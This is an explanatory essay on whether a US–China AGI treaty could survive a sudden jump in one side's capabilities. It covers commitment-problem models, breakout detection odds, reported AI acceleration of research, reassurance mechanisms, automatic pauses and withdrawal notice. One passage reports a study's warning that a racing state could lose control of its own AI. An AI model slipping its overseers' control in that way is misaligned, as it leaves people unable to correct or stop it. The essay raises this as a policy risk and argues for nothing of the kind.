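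## Would an agreement survive a sudden jump in one side's capabilities?

A treaty could fail even if nobody cheated. Suppose an American team found a software change, permitted by the treaty, that let the country's AGI do ten times as much work on the same chips. The treaty would no longer protect China, even though China had complied with it. China's leaders would have to decide whether to rely on American goodwill or act while they still could.

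### Why a stronger state's promises are hard to believe

A state that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* described it, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006, showing that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if neither side misjudges the other. In 1914, for example, Germany's top general, Helmuth von Moltke, urged war soon, partly because he expected Russia to finish rearming within two or three years.

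Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and one of them is about to become weaker. A war today would decide who gets it in both periods, and the declining state would lose 0.1 once by fighting. If that state has a 0.7 chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

To keep the peace, the rising state could offer the declining state everything today, which is worth 1. But tomorrow it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2, that is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from fighting today, so it fights. The rising state would willingly promise it an extra 0.2 tomorrow to avoid the war, but nothing would force the rising state to keep that promise.

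If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 0.5, it can expect 0.4 tomorrow. Peace can then be worth up to 1.4 to it, so a deal is possible. The state breaks even if its chance of winning falls to 0.4.

A longer future makes the problem worse. If ten periods are at stake instead of two, and war causes the same one-time loss, a fall from 0.7 to 0.66 after the first period is enough to make fighting worthwhile. This matters for AGI because a decisive advantage might last indefinitely.

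Nuclear weapons, by contrast, reduce the incentive to fight by increasing the losses from war. If those losses were 0.5 in the two-period example, war would be worth only 0.9 to the declining state, which would do better to take 1 today even if it got nothing tomorrow. But a state that expected its rival to destroy it might count tomorrow as −0.5. Peace would then be worth at most 0.5, less than the 0.9 from war, so the state would still fight. A treaty can therefore help by limiting how far the balance shifts or what the stronger state could do to the weaker one afterward.

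### A faster breakout leaves less warning

A sudden jump could also come from a secret violation. If the other parties had a 10% chance each month of discovering a forbidden project, they would catch a 12-month breakout 72% of the time but a three-month breakout only 27% of the time. In the earlier illustrative calculation, restraint was worthwhile if the others had at least a 50% chance of stopping a cheater. With equally good inspections, the chance of detection is above that threshold for the slower project but below it for the faster one.

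The others also need time to respond. The last column assumes that they need two months:

| Breakout time | Chance of discovery before it succeeds | Chance of discovery with at least two months left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 72% | 65% |
| 6 months | 47% | 34% |
| 3 months | 27% | 10% |

If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, they need about seven months to reach a 50% chance of discovery. To reach it in three months, they would have to double their monthly chance to about 21%. If responding took two of those three months, they would need a 50% chance of finding the project in the first month.

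These figures assume that the monthly chance of detection stays the same when a project speeds up. A project that sped up by using more chips would be easier to notice, but one that sped up because AI systems had found better methods might not be, and it could also need fewer people.

### How quickly could a lead grow?

The companies that build AI reported in 2026 that it was already speeding up their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

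Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the training of a small AI model. In May 2025 its model sped up the training about threefold, and by April 2026 a newer one sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The length of software task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven months. At the newer rate, a rival six months behind has models that can complete tasks only about a third as long.

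AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to propose the next step. The best model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still stepped in at least once during more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that he strongly expects the current speed of progress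 could continue into recursive self-improvement.

The best outside evidence came from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. In August, Epoch AI had found no acceleration.

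If one state doubled its pace of progress and a rival six months behind did not, the gap after a year would be 18 months of progress at the old rate. If the rival also doubled its pace, but six months after the leader did, it would still be six months behind, but that lead could be more dangerous than before because it would contain a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

There are also reasons to expect slower change. Naam (2026) is skeptical of a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but says one could happen if more training doesn't produce good research judgment, or if the supply of chips and electricity holds progress back. A simple forecast by METR, which IFP cites, has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks only by 2032.

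Even without a stall, the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up would limit its overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster and left the other 20% unchanged, research overall would go about 3.6 times faster. Anthropic has already had this problem, with staff unable to review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

A lead in AI research would also take time to become military power. New weapons need factories and testing, and Anthropic does not expect self-improving AI to change industrial production immediately. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since a state could use a better hacking system as soon as it was built.

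### How a leading state might reassure its rivals

A leading state could try to make its promises believable before it gained a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use such an advantage to end their existence as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest argue that this reassurance would serve American interests, because a war to prevent American dominance would do the United States great harm even if it won. They leave agreements among several countries to future research, but many of the measures they discuss could go into a treaty.

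A sudden jump in one state's capabilities could undermine an agreement in two main ways. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. The government's intentions may also change, either because new leaders take over or because the prospect of overwhelming power changes the existing ones. Obedient AGI would make changes of leadership especially worrying, because it would carry out the new leader's orders at once.

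The most familiar way to make a promise credible is to make it in public, so that breaking it damages the state's reputation. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals and lose 30 from the damage to its reputation. It would still gain 70 by breaking its word, and only a penalty of at least 100 would stop it. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other countries might no longer be able to punish a state that had become more powerful than they were.

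Spending money on reassurance in advance is even less effective. If the government spends 30 today, that money is gone whether it later attacks or not, so spending it does not discourage an attack. An aggressive government also has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay the same amount to look peaceful. Patell and Guest find that spreading the payments over many years has the same flaw.

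Collateral that a state gets back if it keeps the agreement is more promising than a loss it can't recover, because the collateral gives the state a reason to comply. But the collateral must be worth more to the state than what it could gain by attacking.

Several measures would need no major technical breakthrough, with the possible exception of the chips:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
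|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives continuing evidence of what the government wants | Private assurances cost nothing |
| Telling AI developers to train models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The AI would refuse to help trample a rival | Such training is unreliable, and anyone with the weights can undo it |
| Chips that keep AI from having certain abilities | The AI would lack the most threatening skills | The chips may be years away, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
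| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their records suggest how they would act | Power may change them, and they will eventually leave |
| Strict rules on how the government uses AI | Audits and public procedures make misuse harder | The obstacles are small |
| More oversight of secret weapons programs | More members of Congress would know about weapons that AI helped to invent | The reform could suggest that such weapons are coming soon |
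| Stronger war powers for Congress | A president would have to consult others before attacking | A fast attack might not count as a war |

AI could easily make a law outdated. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

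Patell and Guest also consider three more speculative mechanisms. With escrow, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips permanently in another country and using them remotely, much as Plan A would put each side's data centers within the other's reach. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a state with powerful AI might take them back by force. If the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, the attacker would have to strike both the host and its rival at once.

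Another idea is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would have to believe that the restriction was real and that it applied to most of the country's forces. The weapon would also have to resist deception from both sides, since its owner might fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. It would only need to detect its own location, which is much easier than determining who attacked first.

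The third mechanism, automatic degradation, would damage or lock a state's own assets if it struck first, for example by cutting power to its military data centers. Patell and Guest compare this to the automatic return of UN sanctions under the Iran nuclear deal. If the leading state could stop the process, it might do so just before an attack. If nobody could stop it, a false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival might cause one deliberately.

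All three mechanisms restrict existing chips or weapons, so a state could get around them by secretly building replacements. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything this drastic today, and they are not sure it should.

They find that reassurance is hardest when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. But a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States is close to one. A calculation (not theirs) shows how this doubt makes reassurance more effective. Suppose a rival will attack if it thinks the chance that the United States will overwhelm it is above 15%. Suppose also that reassurance lowers its estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage from 80% to 30%. If the rival is certain that the advantage is coming, it will attack with or without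 reassurance. If it thinks the chance of the advantage is only 25%, reassurance lowers the overall danger from 20% to 7.5%, and it will wait.

This makes restraint most useful early, while rivals are still unsure. Every new sign of rapid progress would make the same assurances less effective.

### Would a rival really start a war?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a state racing to superintelligence could lose to a rival, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. They think losing control could be far worse than the other two. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race could cause one.

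Some writers take preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looked harmless.

There is some historical precedent for restraint when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about action against China's nuclear program. The following year, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. But a decisive advantage from AGI might leave the other side defenseless, a threat the United States did not face from one Chinese bomb.

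Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent that outcome, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

Their first reason for doubt is already weakening, since the American and Chinese leaders held talks in 2026 on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Good inspections could weaken it further. If inspectors reported that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, their government would have early warning, but it would also have the kind of evidence that Rendall and colleagues think could lead to an attack.

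States could also overestimate the threat. Fearon, whose work explains why a declining state might fight, doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to find every submarine or stop every missile, and that even superintelligence would struggle to get around them. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still retaliate and would have much less reason to attack first. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might start a war anyway.

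### Reviews and automatic pauses

Treaties often include clauses for changing circumstances. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires a scientific assessment at least every four years. A two-thirds majority with enough support from both rich and developing countries can then tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. This has worked well for chemicals, but AI changes much faster. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let a majority overrule them.

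A treaty could instead require a review whenever progress crossed an agreed threshold. Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

Recent experience suggests that governments would argue about whether they had reached such a threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. Days later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to three times includes values on both sides of the threshold, even though its investigators had unusually deep access. Two rival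 governments would have less access and more reason to disagree. A lower threshold would be safer but would cause more false alarms.

An automatic pause would avoid a long negotiation after a jump, when the state that had gained would have the least reason to agree to pause. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Goldstein points out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China.

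The treaty could make the pause begin by default unless both governments voted to continue, so neither could block it alone. But a state that had fallen behind would have a reason to trigger the pause and prolong it, so the treaty would need a limit on the pause's length or an independent panel that could end it.

The pause would also have to cover the right work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the company's computing for training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI had not tried to stop all research, but a government under a pause could likewise move its chips to whatever work the rules still allowed.

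A pause also lets the leading state keep whatever it has already gained. In the two-period example, the pause would prevent war only if it began before the declining state's chance of winning fell below 0.4. A later pause would preserve the lead permanently, or at least until the pause ended.

### Sharing advances and giving notice

Sharing a breakthrough could partly reverse the shift. If sharing raised the declining state's future chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5, a deal would be possible again. But the leading state would have to share after the jump, when it had the most to lose from sharing. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defenses with the Soviet Union once they were ready. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

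The parties could make such a promise more credible by sharing continuously, before anyone knew which discoveries would matter most. Giving a rival the model weights would be more reassuring than giving it access to an AI service, because the leading state could cut off access at any time but could not take back copied weights. Handing over weights would also be much harder for the leading state to accept, and it would put dangerous abilities in more hands.

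Safety research would be easier to share. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Similar sharing could make AI accidents less likely and show that a state did not want a race, but it would do little to restore the balance of power.

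Many treaties require notice before a party leaves. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Such clauses give the other parties time to negotiate or prepare, but only if the departing state keeps complying in the meantime. In 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

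For AGI, the notice period would have to be longer than the breakout time, and inspectors would have to stay throughout the notice period. The treaty could also forbid a state from suspending its notice and using the remaining days later. A state that had just made a decisive discovery might still expel the inspectors without notice. The others would then know immediately that something was wrong, instead of having a 10% chance each month of finding out. If the breakout took three months, they would have nearly all of that time to respond.
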